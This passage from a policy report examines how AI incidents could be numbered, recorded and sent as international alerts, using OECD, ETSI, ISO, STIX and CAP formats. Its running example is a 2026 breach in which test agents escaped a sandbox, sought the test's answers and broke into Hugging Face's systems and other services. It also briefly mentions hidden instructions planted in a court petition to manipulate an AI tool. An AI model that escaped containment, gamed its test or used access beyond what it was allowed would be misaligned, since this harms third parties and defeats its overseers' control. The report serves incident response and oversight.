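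A prompt that defeats the safeguards of many companies' models is harder to number. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal, and whoever finds one currently has to report it to each company separately. The rule of one flaw per number does not settle whether this is one flaw or several, because the models may share no code. A single number for the technique, with a list of the models it works on, would probably be more useful than an unconnected entry for each model.

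People look up a CVE number to find out whether they have the faulty version, but they look up an incident number to find out what happened, to whom, and whether it is over. An incident cannot be patched, and it may have occurred even if nobody can reproduce it.

| Case | Suitable number |
|---|---|
| The flaw in JFrog's package service | CVE number |
| An email that makes an AI assistant leak data | CVE number, even if only the provider can fix it |
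| A security defect in a downloadable model | CVE number for that exact version |
| A prompt that defeats many companies' safeguards | One number for the technique, with a list of affected models |
| The breach of Hugging Face | Incident number, with links to the CVE numbers of the flaws the agents used |
| Agents that leave a sandbox but do no harm | Number in the incident series, marked as a hazard |
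| A chatbot's dangerous medical advice to one person | Incident number only, since CVE covers security flaws |

The links matter because one incident can involve several flaws, and one flaw can lead to incidents in many countries. A government that received an alert about the Hugging Face breach could follow the link to the package service flaw and check its own systems, even if it had never used Hugging Face.

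Cybersecurity never built a worldwide equivalent of CVE for incidents, so it offers no ready-made scheme to copy. Response teams use their own tracking numbers, and AI incident databases number their own entries. IODEF, the format that European teams found too complicated, did handle this sensibly. An incident's identifier included the name of the team that issued it, much as a GCVE identifier includes its authority's number, and the record had a field for the numbers other teams had given the same incident.

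The July breach shows why that field is necessary. Hugging Face could have issued an incident number with its public disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI's staff, investigating an odd alarm three days later, would have opened a second one. No numbering rule could have prevented the duplicate, because nobody yet knew the two cases were the same. Once the companies compared their evidence, they could have linked the numbers so that anyone with either one could find the full story. The accounts that agents hijacked at Hugging Face in May would need their own number, with a note that any connection to the breach was unproven.

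An incident scheme therefore has to let people issue a number before they know much about the incident, and merge or split cases later without deleting the old numbers. It should also copy CVE's reserved state, so a few affected organisations can refer to an incident before it becomes public.

These requirements favour a decentralised design more strongly for AI incidents than for software flaws. The first organisation to notice an AI incident could be anywhere, and it should not have to wait for an office abroad to approve a number. Duplicates also do less harm, since people will mostly read incident records one at a time, whereas scanning tools check CVE numbers against whole networks. ETSI borrowed GCVE's decentralised model for its framework for finding AI incident records. The main drawback is that if three organisations number the same event, anyone counting AI incidents will have to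 find the duplicates first.

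## A common record for AI incidents

An incident number shows that two organisations are discussing the same event, but they also need a common way to describe it. In 2025, the OECD published the leading candidate for a common record format, and ETSI and ISO are building on it.

### Twelve forms, 132 converters

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting forms from 11 organisations (OpenAI has two). Exchanging records among all 12 would require converters, programs that rewrite a record from one format into another. Each form would need a converter to each of the 11 others, which makes 12 × 11 = 132 one-way converters. With a common format, each form would need only two, one in each direction, for a total of 24.

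A common format saves more converters as more organisations join. Adding a thirteenth form would require two new converters with a common format and 24 without one. Changing one of the original twelve forms would also take less work, since its owner would update two converters instead of 22.

The arithmetic depends on the forms collecting roughly the same facts, which they don't at present. The shortest of the 12, OpenAI's form for security flaws, has seven fields, and the longest, from MITRE, has 53. The number of required fields ranges from four to about 20. Some forms accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and AI companies take reports only about their own systems. The categories of harm differ too, though a converter can translate one organisation's term into another's. A converter cannot supply information that was never collected, such as whether a flaw is already public.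 Recipients told the researchers that they need to know this to set priorities, but only the forms from Google and CERT/CC have a field for it.

### The OECD's 29 fields

Perset and colleagues drew the OECD framework from four existing resources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems; the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit; the OECD's portal on product recalls, which covers 47 jurisdictions; and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from the news. Together these contained 88 possible fields. The OECD kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 more to cover what those ten left out.

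| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; AI principles involved |
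| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce; anything else |

Many fields have a fixed list of values. Severity, for example, can be hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster. Fixed values make records easier to compare, and a form could display them in Japanese without changing the underlying data. Most lists also allow "other", with an explanation.

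The OECD made only seven fields mandatory because it wants anyone to be able to report, including members of the public, who may not know which version of a model a bank was using. This is sensible for a public database but could cause trouble in an alert, since a record with all seven fields filled in may still leave out when and where the incident happened and whose system was involved. The OECD expects some organisations to make more fields mandatory. An alert system could require the date and country, provided it accepted "unknown" as an answer.

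The Global Partnership on AI, a group of 44 countries that works with the OECD, approved the framework in December 2024. Countries can use it as they like, and the OECD has encouraged national authorities to test it. The OECD also planned to let outsiders submit incidents to its Monitor using the same fields.

### ETSI's container and its faults

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) turns the list of fields in the OECD's policy paper into a "common container", a file format that lets a computer check whether a record is valid. The format is written in JSON, which most programming languages can read. It has 30 fields, the OECD's 29 and one for the version of the format. Eight are required, the OECD's seven and the version number.

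ETSI published the specification in March 2026, but the schema, the template software would use to check a record, does not work as printed. Several commas are missing, so a program cannot read it, and two web addresses still contain the placeholder "[tbd]". The severity list includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster". The list of AI tasks no longer includes "content generation", which is what most chatbots and image generators do. For some fields, the text lets people choose several values or write their own, but the schema allows only one value from the list.

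A programmer could probably fix all of this in an afternoon, but different programmers might fix it in slightly different ways and produce files that the others' software rejects. ETSI should issue a corrected version before many people adopt the format.

The container and the OECD's list also lack fields for an incident number, links to other records of the same event, a Traffic Light Protocol label, and whether a record is a first report or a correction. An alert would need all of these. People could put them under "additional information", but software would have trouble finding them there.

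ETSI plans a third part, the "security container", for security incidents, but has so far published only its title and none of its fields. In June 2026 the ETSI committee's page, *TC SAI*, listed the first two parts among its standards but not the third.

### ISO/IEC 25870

In spring 2025 the OECD asked the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI to turn its framework into an international standard. The resulting project is ISO/IEC 25870. The proposal, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, warned that countries would otherwise develop separate frameworks, which would be much harder to align later.

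The committee registered the project in July 2025. By May 2026 it had a working draft with 36 data elements in five categories, according to the project's editor, Michael Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. The largest category describes the harm. The drafters want to stay compatible with the OECD's list, and they have compared it with other schemes for reporting software flaws, faulty medical devices and unsafe consumer products. In June ISO still listed the project at the stage it had reached on registration. The target for publication is October 2027.

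The standard will cover only the contents of a record. Garris says it will not specify who must report, when, or to whom, or who should run the system that receives reports. This narrow scope should make agreement easier, because governments with different laws can still use the same fields.

The ISO draft defines an AI incident more broadly than the OECD does, as an event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. An agent that got out of a sandbox but did no harm could count as an incident under the ISO draft, whereas the OECD would call it a hazard. Converters could handle the difference if every record kept the OECD's severity value, but people comparing totals from the two systems would still have to know about it.

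### One report for many recipients

While the standards bodies work on formats, Longpre and colleagues have built a tool called FLARE-AI that lets someone write one report and send it to several organisations. They consulted experts from 32 organisations about the design, and some of the security researchers among them tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

The person filing a report first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI directs the person to the proper authorities and goes no further, because sending the material even as evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the form shows the fields relevant to that kind of problem. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can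 have up to 30.

FLARE-AI then produces a file in JSON-LD, a version of JSON that can link each field to a published definition. If the report concerns a particular model, the software suggests sending the file to the model's developer and any suitable response teams and databases. The reporter chooses the recipients, and FLARE-AI sends the file by email or directly to their systems. Reporters can also download the file and send it themselves, and the service does not need to keep a copy.

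FLARE-AI solves a problem for a researcher who has found one flaw in five companies' models. It is less suited to official incident reports because it does not produce the forms that particular regulators require. It is too early to tell whether it will lead people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster. Most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe. FLARE-AI uses its own selection of fields and categories, so linking it to ETSI's container would require a converter, but its developers designed it so that others can swap in new categories as standards mature.

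### Why safety and security records differ

Many AI incidents have no attacker. For example, a facial recognition system may repeatedly fail to recognise people with certain features, even though nobody is trying to deceive it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI site, contrasts this with people who change their appearance to avoid a security camera. Someone investigating the biased system needs to know who was harmed and how. A security team investigating the evasion also needs to know how easily others could copy the method, how many attackers already know it, and which other products share the weakness.

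The answers affect whom the team should tell. If attackers already know about a flaw, a public warning does little additional damage and may help defenders. If almost nobody knows, it is usually better to keep the details private until the flaw is fixed. The OECD's list lacks the fields needed to make this judgment. They should not be compulsory for every report, however, because a welfare office reporting biased decisions would then face a page of irrelevant questions about attacks.

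Most known AI incidents may not involve an attacker. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. The sample ends before chatbots and agents came into wide use, and companies often keep attacks quiet, so the share today could be quite different. Still, the figure suggests that a format designed around attackers would have suited few of the older incidents.

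Some cases are hard to place on either side. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, Sean McGregor (2026), director of the AI Incident Database, separates accidents, attacks on AI systems, and misuse. He treats misuse as a security incident if a hosted model was supposed to refuse the request. Two people could therefore make the same fake video and cause the same harm, but only the one who got past a company's safeguards would have caused a security incident.

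The post on the OECD's site proposes either adding security fields to the common record or handling security incidents through a separate but compatible process. One core record with extensions seems better. The basic facts about the event and its harm are useful whether or not the incident involves security, and a sender could share the core widely while sending the security extension to fewer people. If an apparent accident turned out to be an attack, staff could add the extension without starting a new record.

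An extension for attacks on AI systems would still have handled the Hugging Face breach badly, because the AI agents were the intruders and no person had told them to attack the company. Responders would have wanted to record which tools and credentials the agents had, how they got out of the sandbox, and whether anyone could still stop them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that existing schemes need more fields for incidents involving agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database that already requires fields on how an agent failed and marks an entry as missing if the evidence does not support it.

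Extensions can also multiply until users no longer share a common format in practice. This is roughly what happened with IODEF, an incident format whose many options European response teams had to negotiate with each partner. Every program should therefore be able to ignore an extension it does not recognise and still read the core. The core should contain the facts every recipient needs, such as whether the incident is still going on.

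### The Hugging Face breach as a record

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests a 24-hour reporting deadline for the most severe incidents. When Hugging Face published its warning about the July breach, on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents had attacked it. Its staff therefore could not have completed the fields in the OECD's record that depend on that fact within a day of noticing the intrusion.

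The table shows what Hugging Face might enter with hindsight. An asterisk marks a mandatory field.

| Field | Entry with hindsight | Possible in the first 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Title* | AI agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Probably |
| Description* | Agents left a test sandbox, looked for the test's answers and broke into Hugging Face | Only the break-in |
| How the AI system relates to the incident* | Direct cause; human error | Only as a guess |
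| Who is reporting* | Hugging Face, an affected party | Yes |
| Supporting material* | Both companies' published accounts | Only Hugging Face's own evidence |
| Severity* | Incident, possibly serious | Provisional |
| Type of harm* | Economic or property; reputational | Provisional |
| Date of first occurrence | 11 July 2026 | Provisional |
| Country | Depends on whether one counts the servers, the companies or their users | Provisional |
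| Name and version of the system | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model | **No** |
| Developer | OpenAI | **No** |
| Amount of harm | 41 production workers on which agents ran code; four private repositories downloaded | Estimate at best |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face and the owners of four other services | Only Hugging Face |
| Business function | Research and development | **No** |
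| Level of autonomy | High | Probably |
| Action taken | Closed the holes, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials | Work in progress |

Hugging Face could have filled in all seven of the OECD's mandatory fields on the first day, so the short list works reasonably well for a quick warning. But at least one entry might have been wrong. One of the company's two theories was that someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, so staff might have chosen "intentional misuse" to describe how the AI system was involved.

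*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that whoever files a report label it as initial, follow-up or final, and that the body receiving it issue a number to connect the versions. In the initial report, the sender would mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. Hugging Face could then have sent a record on the first day with the developer marked "unknown". That would have been more useful than a blank, because it would have given every company testing agents that week a reason to check its own logs.

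OpenAI's record would have had the opposite gaps. When the company's internal alarm went off on 19 July, its staff could have named the developer and probably the models, but they did not yet know that Hugging Face was the victim. Matching the two records would have required technical traces such as account names, server names and connection times. Both companies held these, but the common container has no proper place for them, so they should be among the first fields in a security extension.

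### Where the formats break

Free text is the most common weak point. People can write almost anything in ETSI's fields for the title, product and developer, so a search for "OpenAI" will miss a record in which somebody typed "the maker of ChatGPT". Long descriptions can also reveal private details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative with categories, each broad enough to contain a fair number of reports, and gives VERIS, an existing scheme for describing security incidents, as an example. Categories record less detail, so the paper also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce a fault, and for courts.

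Alerts still need at least a few sentences of narrative. The OECD's list of AI tasks includes chatbots, forecasting and planning, but nothing close to breaking into other companies' servers. A recipient who saw only the coded values for the July breach would have had little idea what to look for. A short description next to the coded fields is a reasonable compromise, as long as the sender leaves out personal data.

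Missing model versions are harder to fix because the person reporting often cannot see the version. ETSI's container has one free-text field for the model's name and version. Separate fields would help, as would recording the exact time of use, because a company may be able to work out from its logs which version was running. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggests linking incident reports to the registers of AI systems that some governments keep. This could work well for a benefits agency's software, but an unreleased research model like the one in the July breach would not be in a public register.

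People may also disagree about the cause long after the facts are known. The AI Incident Database includes a case in which a Character.ai chatbot allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. A grieving family might choose "direct cause", while the company might choose "human error" or reject the record. The proposal for ISO/IEC 25870 leaves proof of cause and effect to the competent authority. But the OECD's field for how the system was involved is mandatory, and its first option is "direct cause". A company's lawyers will probably advise against selecting it. McGregor also notes that product liability makes it politically difficult to collect data on accidents, even though companies need such data to improve their products.

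Better wording would reduce the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* suggests listing possible factors, such as data, the model, how people used it or governance failures, instead of asking for the likely cause. A record could also show who made each claim and let a second party add a different one. Readers would then see that the cause was in dispute, which is more accurate than showing only the first answer submitted.

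Double counting affects anyone who uses the records as statistics. The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, but several reports can describe the same incident. Its editors group them by hand, and the OECD's Monitor groups news articles. In the July case, Hugging Face, OpenAI, the EU's AI Office and the owners of four other services could each have opened a record. Software would have struggled to match Hugging Face's record with OpenAI's, because neither company's first record could have named the other company.

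Duplicate records are somewhat useful because a second account lets investigators check the first. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends public support for independent databases partly so that others can check what companies report. Duplicate records should therefore stay separate but linked, and only one should count toward incident totals.

Even with perfect links, somebody has to decide what counts as one incident. The agents broke into Hugging Face and used accounts on four other services, which could count as one incident or five. Neither the OECD's 29 fields nor ETSI's container specifies how to count them. If one country counts campaigns and another counts victims, the second will record more incidents and appear to have more dangerous AI.

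## Finding repositories and sending alerts

Several public databases collect records of AI incidents, but none sends prompt warnings to the people who may need to act. In March 2026, ETSI published a format for directories that would help people find such databases. Delivering alerts is a separate task, and cybersecurity and disaster management already have standards for it.

### What the existing databases do

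Booth (2026), in TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. Its editors annotate the reports by hand and number each incident. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), one of the editors, counts 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. A later entry on the database's *Large language model developers* page is numbered 1783.

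Atherton warns that the time between an event and the assignment of its incident number varies widely, and that the collection partly reflects what the editors chose to research. For example, he worked backwards through local news from Kosovo, so the summer batch has at least 15 entries from there. The editors created an entry for the Hugging Face breach on 22 July, six days after the company disclosed it, according to a note in the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), the Japanese version of the page. The English version, *Incident 1604*, now links to 12 reports and gives a timeline.

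The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Two OpenAI language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and everything else. A third model writes the title, summary and other details from the top three articles on each event. The page puts the number of incidents and hazards found each day at around 10 in one place and 30 in another. In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The OECD does not verify the news reports, and it is still developing a process for outsiders to submit incidents.

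The Monitor processes events that are one to four days old, and articles that appear later are likely to end up in a separate record. The Hugging Face breach has at least six records, dated from 21 to 31 July. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the hack to 22 July, nine days after it ended. According to the summary of another record, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), no agents left OpenAI's network, which is misleading at best because agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines.

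AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is closer to a catalogue of flaws. A US non-profit runs it, and its entries are meant to give enough detail to reproduce a failure in a particular model or dataset. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes an update that added 277 reports, drawn from published CVE records, automated tests of language models and failures found by outside companies. The team plans a new release every week or two. It now files every new entry as a "report" and has stopped adding to its "vulnerability" category, because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

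All three are useful for research, but they mostly depend on others to find or publish the facts, and none tracks who is exposed to a problem. The AI Incident Database can notify subscribers of new incidents, but only after an editor has made an entry. National response teams may not learn much sooner. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's team, reported on 31 July that the agents had reached more services than OpenAI first reported, three days after OpenAI made that public.

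### ETSI's directory

McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, always expected companies and governments to build and share their own incident collections. In June 2026, he wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this had not happened in the way he had hoped (McGregor, 2026). If more collections do appear, people will need a way to find them, which the first part of ETSI's specification is meant to provide.

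ETSI calls the scheme AI Common Incident Expression, or AICIE. Each entry in a directory describes one resource in seven fields, five of them mandatory. An entry for the AI Incident Database might look like this:

| Field | Mandatory? | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| AICIEversion | Yes | 1.0.1 |
| AICIEresourcetype | Yes | repository |
| AICIEresourcename | Yes | AI Incident Database |
| AICIEresourceaddress | Yes | The database's web address |
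| AICIEresourcecontact | Yes | Responsible AI Collaborative, with a postal and email address |
| AICIEresourceaccess | No | Left blank, which means open to everyone |
| AICIEresourceadd | No | Media reports, grouped and annotated by editors |

Resources have four standard types. A "repository" holds incident records, and a "spec" is a technical specification for reporting incidents. "Enrichment" covers supporting information, such as an inventory of an AI system's components. A "list" is another directory of the same kind.

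The "list" type allows the scheme to work without a central office, an idea ETSI took from GCVE. Suppose a Japanese agency publishes a directory that includes its own repository and a "list" entry for ETSI's directory. A program that starts from the agency's directory can follow that entry, read ETSI's directory and copy any entries the agency lacks. ETSI can do the same in the other direction. If one server fails, the copies survive elsewhere. A group of companies could also run a closed directory for its members and mark it as closed in the access field.

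The seven fields include neither a date nor a signature, which is a weakness when directories copy entries from each other. A program that finds two versions of an entry cannot determine from the fields which is newer. Someone could also add a fake repository with a convincing name, and other directories might copy it before anyone noticed. Date and signature fields would be easy to add.

The specification shares some faults with its companion on record formats. Missing punctuation makes the printed schema unreadable to software. The text allows any one-word type of resource, but the schema accepts only the four standard types. In one of ETSI's examples, a directory of "resources known to ETSI" is labelled a repository instead of a list, and its address ends in "[TBD]".

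Even with all these problems fixed, the framework would only help people find resources, not deliver alerts. A response team that consulted a complete directory on 16 July could have found the AI Incident Database, but the database had no entry on the breach until the following week.

### How security teams exchange threat data

ETSI's starting point was an older ITU standard, Recommendation X.1500, which gives an overview of how organisations exchange cybersecurity information. It divides the work into five activities:

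- structuring the information for exchange;
- identifying and discovering information and the organisations that hold it;
- establishing trust and agreeing on policy between the parties;
- requesting information and responding to requests;
- assuring the integrity of the exchange, so that nobody can alter a message unnoticed.

For AI incidents, the OECD and ETSI record formats cover much of the first activity, and ETSI's directory covers part of the second. FIRST's vetting and the Traffic Light Protocol help with trust. The fourth activity fits alerts less well, because alerts must reach people who have not requested anything.

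Security teams often use two OASIS standards together, one to structure threat information and one to exchange it. The first, Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), describes a threat as a set of linked JSON objects, each with its own identifier and date. For the July breach, one object could identify Hugging Face as the victim and another could give the CVE number of a flaw the agents had used. A third, called an indicator, could contain a pattern for software to look for in its logs, such as an internet address, and the period for which the pattern is valid. Relationship objects link the others, for example by recording that the address is a sign of a particular attack campaign. A sender can attach a Traffic Light Protocol label to any object.

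Indicators could have been useful in July. According to the AI Incident Database, the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack between 9 and 13 July. If some of these links appeared in Hugging Face's logs, an indicator listing them would have let every AI developer search its own outgoing traffic for a match. But companies usually search for attacks on themselves, and OpenAI would have had to search for attacks by its own systems on someone else.

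STIX fits the rest of the breach less well. In version 2.1, a "threat actor" is a person, group or organisation believed to have malicious intent, which does not describe OpenAI or its agents. A sender could call the agents a tool or malware, but both labels suggest somebody was using them to attack. The incident object is only a placeholder with a name and a description. STIX allows extensions, so an AI security group could define an object for an autonomous agent, with fields for its developer, its tools and whether anyone can still stop it.

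Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is the companion standard for moving these objects between organisations:

1. The sender posts STIX objects to a collection on a TAXII server.
2. The server checks the sender's credentials and reports which objects it has accepted.
3. Each subscriber's software connects at intervals over an encrypted link and asks for everything added since its last visit.
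4. The software passes new indicators to the subscriber's monitoring tools.

TAXII 2.1 reserves a place for "channels" that would push messages to subscribers, but does not define how they work. An alert therefore waits on the server until each subscriber's software next checks for it. With hourly checks, the average delay is half an hour, which is fine for updating a monitoring tool. But TAXII does not page anyone, and the sender cannot tell from the exchange whether a person has read the message.

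### The Common Alerting Protocol

Disaster agencies had to find ways to reach people quickly long before AI developers did. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), another OASIS standard, provides a single format for warnings of floods, earthquakes, chemical leaks and other dangers. An agency writes one message, and different systems can turn it into a text on a phone, a television caption or a siren. The ITU adopted CAP as Recommendation X.1303 and promotes it so that different warning channels work together, as described in its *Report on activities related to Climate Change Monitoring & Adaptation* (2026). However, a common format does not guarantee that warnings reach people. By the ITU's count, only 37 countries use cell broadcast, which sends a warning to every phone in an area.

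Most of CAP's main fields could carry over to AI alerts, some with changes:

| Field | Meaning in a disaster warning | Use in an AI alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The authority that issued the message | Unchanged |
| Status | Whether the message is real, an exercise or a test | Unchanged |
| Urgency | How soon people should act: immediately, within the hour, in the near future, or no longer | Unchanged |
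| Severity | The threat to life or property, from minor to extreme | Add threats to computer systems and rights |
| Certainty | Observed, likely (more than 50%), possible or unlikely | Give separate values for the event and its cause |
| Area | A named place, often with map coordinates | Usually replace with the systems and people at risk |
| Expiry | When the information stops being valid | Also use as a deadline for an update |

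CAP's severity differs from the OECD field of the same name, which depends on whether harm has already occurred. In CAP, an agent's escape that has harmed no one so far could still be "extreme" because of what might happen next. An alert system should use the CAP sense to decide whom to wake up. Setting the level too low can be harmful. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones, which has an entry in Atherton's list, reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

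An AI incident alert also has to state certainty more carefully than a storm warning does. On 16 July, a single certainty value for the whole message would have either made the intrusion look doubtful or made Hugging Face's guesses about its source look firm.

The area field is the hardest to adapt. A flood threatens people in a particular valley, but a flaw in a popular chatbot may affect users in almost every country, most of whom can do nothing about it. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can fix the flaw and use its customer records to reach the people who need to act. If anyone can download the model, nobody has a complete list of users, and a public warning may be the only way to reach everyone using it.

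An escaped agent can also harm people who have never used the model, and the people best able to stop it may work for a developer nobody has identified yet. An AI alert should therefore have separate entries for the affected system, the people at risk and the people who may be able to stop it. On 16 July, that last entry could have been "any company testing autonomous agents".

This does not require a completely new protocol. CAP's area section is optional, and senders can add their own named values to a message. But existing warning software could not interpret those values, so the text of the alert would have to make sense without them.

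Storm warnings usually expire when the storm is due to pass, but a stolen credential stays dangerous until somebody replaces it, and an agent may keep running as long as it has access to a computer. If an AI alert expired after 24 hours, recipients might think the danger was over. It would be safer for the sender to promise an update by then, even if only to report that nothing has changed.

### Routing an alert about the Hugging Face breach

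A shared system could send people a short CAP-style alert with a STIX attachment for their software. The following example uses dates and facts from the July breach, but the messages are imaginary.

1. **Hugging Face writes and signs the alert.** On 16 July Hugging Face knows that an autonomous agent system got into some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. It has found no tampering with its public models and is still checking customer data. The alert gives these facts, marks the developer as unknown and asks AI companies whether any of their agents have contacted Hugging Face in the past two weeks. Hugging Face adds a digital signature, which only the holder of its private key can produce.
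2. **The host authenticates the alert.** The host checks the signature against the public key that Hugging Face registered when it joined. It also calls a telephone number already on file, in case an intruder has stolen the private key. It confirms that Hugging Face sent the message but does not wait to verify the whole story.
3. **The host limits access.** Anyone may read the basic alert, since Hugging Face is publishing the same facts that day. AI developers and national response teams also receive the indicators, under a Traffic Light Protocol label that keeps them inside each organisation.
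4. **Recipients acknowledge it.** Their software confirms delivery within seconds. A named person at each AI company then has a day to reply that the company has searched its logs, and what it found. The host phones any company that has not replied.
5. **Hugging Face and OpenAI send updates.** On 21 July an update names OpenAI as the source. It refers to the first message by number and replaces it, so it has to repeat everything recipients still need to know. When OpenAI identifies the four other services, it warns their owners at once and then sends a wider update.
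6. **The companies cancel the alert.** They do this once the agents have stopped and the owners of stolen credentials have replaced them. The cancellation gives the reason, because recipients need to know whether a danger has passed or never existed.

The main benefit would probably come from the acknowledgements. Much of the information in the first alert was already public on 16 July, but a direct question to OpenAI about its agents, with a deadline, would have given someone there a reason to look through the test logs two or three days before the internal alarm. The question would still have had to reach someone who knew about the tests, which should be more likely now that OpenAI has begun to centralise its incident response.

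Some updates would have been provisional, because at the end of July OpenAI was still working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. Not every new finding needs an alert. Researchers published a technical reconstruction of the agents' activity on 25 September, and by then adding it to the incident's record would have been enough.

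Cancelling an alert should also have no effect on legal proceedings. A company might hesitate to cancel an alert if lawyers could later present the cancellation as a statement that nobody had done anything wrong. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

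### How alerts can fail

Recipients who believed a forged alert might block a competitor's service, shut down a model that hospitals rely on or install a harmful "repair". Signatures make it much harder to impersonate a registered sender, but they cannot show that a message is true. In one case on Atherton's list, a security firm's AI-assisted threat report allegedly led to a company called MeetingTV having its web domains blocked. In another, an apparently AI-generated image reportedly misled authorities searching for an escaped wolf in Daejeon, South Korea. Recipients should be able to see what evidence supports an alert and how certain the sender is, particularly before they do anything hard to reverse.

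Alerts can also carry hidden instructions for AI systems that read them. Someone reportedly hid such instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to manipulate the AI tool that would process it. A response team that uses a language model to summarise incoming alerts should prevent that model from acting on anything in the text.

False alerts can also result from mistakes. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a real warning of an incoming ballistic missile during a drill. The agency had no correction message ready and took 38 minutes to send one to people's phones. An AI alert system should have a cancellation template from the start and test it regularly, using the status field to mark the tests.

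Too many alerts would be nearly as bad as false ones. If every record in the OECD's Monitor triggered an alert, each recipient would get between about 3,700 and 11,000 a year, and a small national team would soon stop reading them. Grouping messages by incident and sending less urgent cases in a daily summary would help. The host also needs to limit how many messages one sender can submit, because AI agents can produce them very quickly, as the million shortened links suggest. AVID already has a tool that turns a single web address into a draft report. It saves honest reporters a lot of typing, but a similar tool could flood an open channel with plausible but false reports.

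Detailed alerts may also help attackers. If each of FIRST's 820 member teams independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a message, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^820, or about 56%. With ten recipients, it would be about 1%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw should go only to the few people who can repair it. Everyone else can usually protect themselves with less information, such as the name of the product and a setting to change, although this leaves some defenders unable to check whether the advice is right.

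Finally, the incident may have compromised the network that carries the alert. According to the AI Incident Database, the agents in July tried to access Hugging Face's private messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It is not clear whether they succeeded, but access might have let them read the staff's plans for stopping them. Members of an alert system should therefore exchange telephone numbers and encryption keys in advance, as FIRST's members do, and the host should be able to send alerts through at least two services that do not share a supplier. The ITU similarly recommends using mobile alerts, broadcasting, satellites and community networks as alternatives to one another in disasters.

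The OECD's Monitor uses OpenAI's models to classify incidents, including those that OpenAI's models cause. This is probably harmless in a research database that runs a few days behind the news, but an alert service that depended on one company's models could stop working during an incident that forced the company to take them offline. Response teams that use an AI model to sort alerts need people who can sort them by hand, or at least a second model from another company.

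## Deciding when an incident warrants an international alert

Most AI incidents do not need an international alert, so the system needs criteria for identifying the few that other countries should hear about immediately. Public health and nuclear safety already have such criteria, and researchers published a detailed proposal for AI in April 2026.

### Triggers in public health and nuclear safety

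The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that might become international emergencies. Officials decide which events qualify with a one-page flowchart, Annex 2 of the regulations. WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* contains four questions:

- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
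- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is it likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade between countries?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO. Otherwise officials reassess the event when they learn more. Officials skip the questions for four diseases because a single case is alarming enough: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For several others, including cholera and Ebola, they must always go through the questions. The 2024 amendments, in a text from the Council of the EU, add clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which is how Covid-19 first appeared.

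Officials do not have to know the cause of an event before they notify WHO, and notifying WHO does not declare an emergency. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. This should make it easier to notify early, since a government only has to say that an event might be serious.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is used to tell the public how bad an event is. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. The rating does not determine whether a government must warn other countries. Under a convention that governments adopted five months after Chernobyl, that duty depends on whether radiation could cross a border, however mild the accident is at home (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Designing escalation criteria for international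 AI incident response*).

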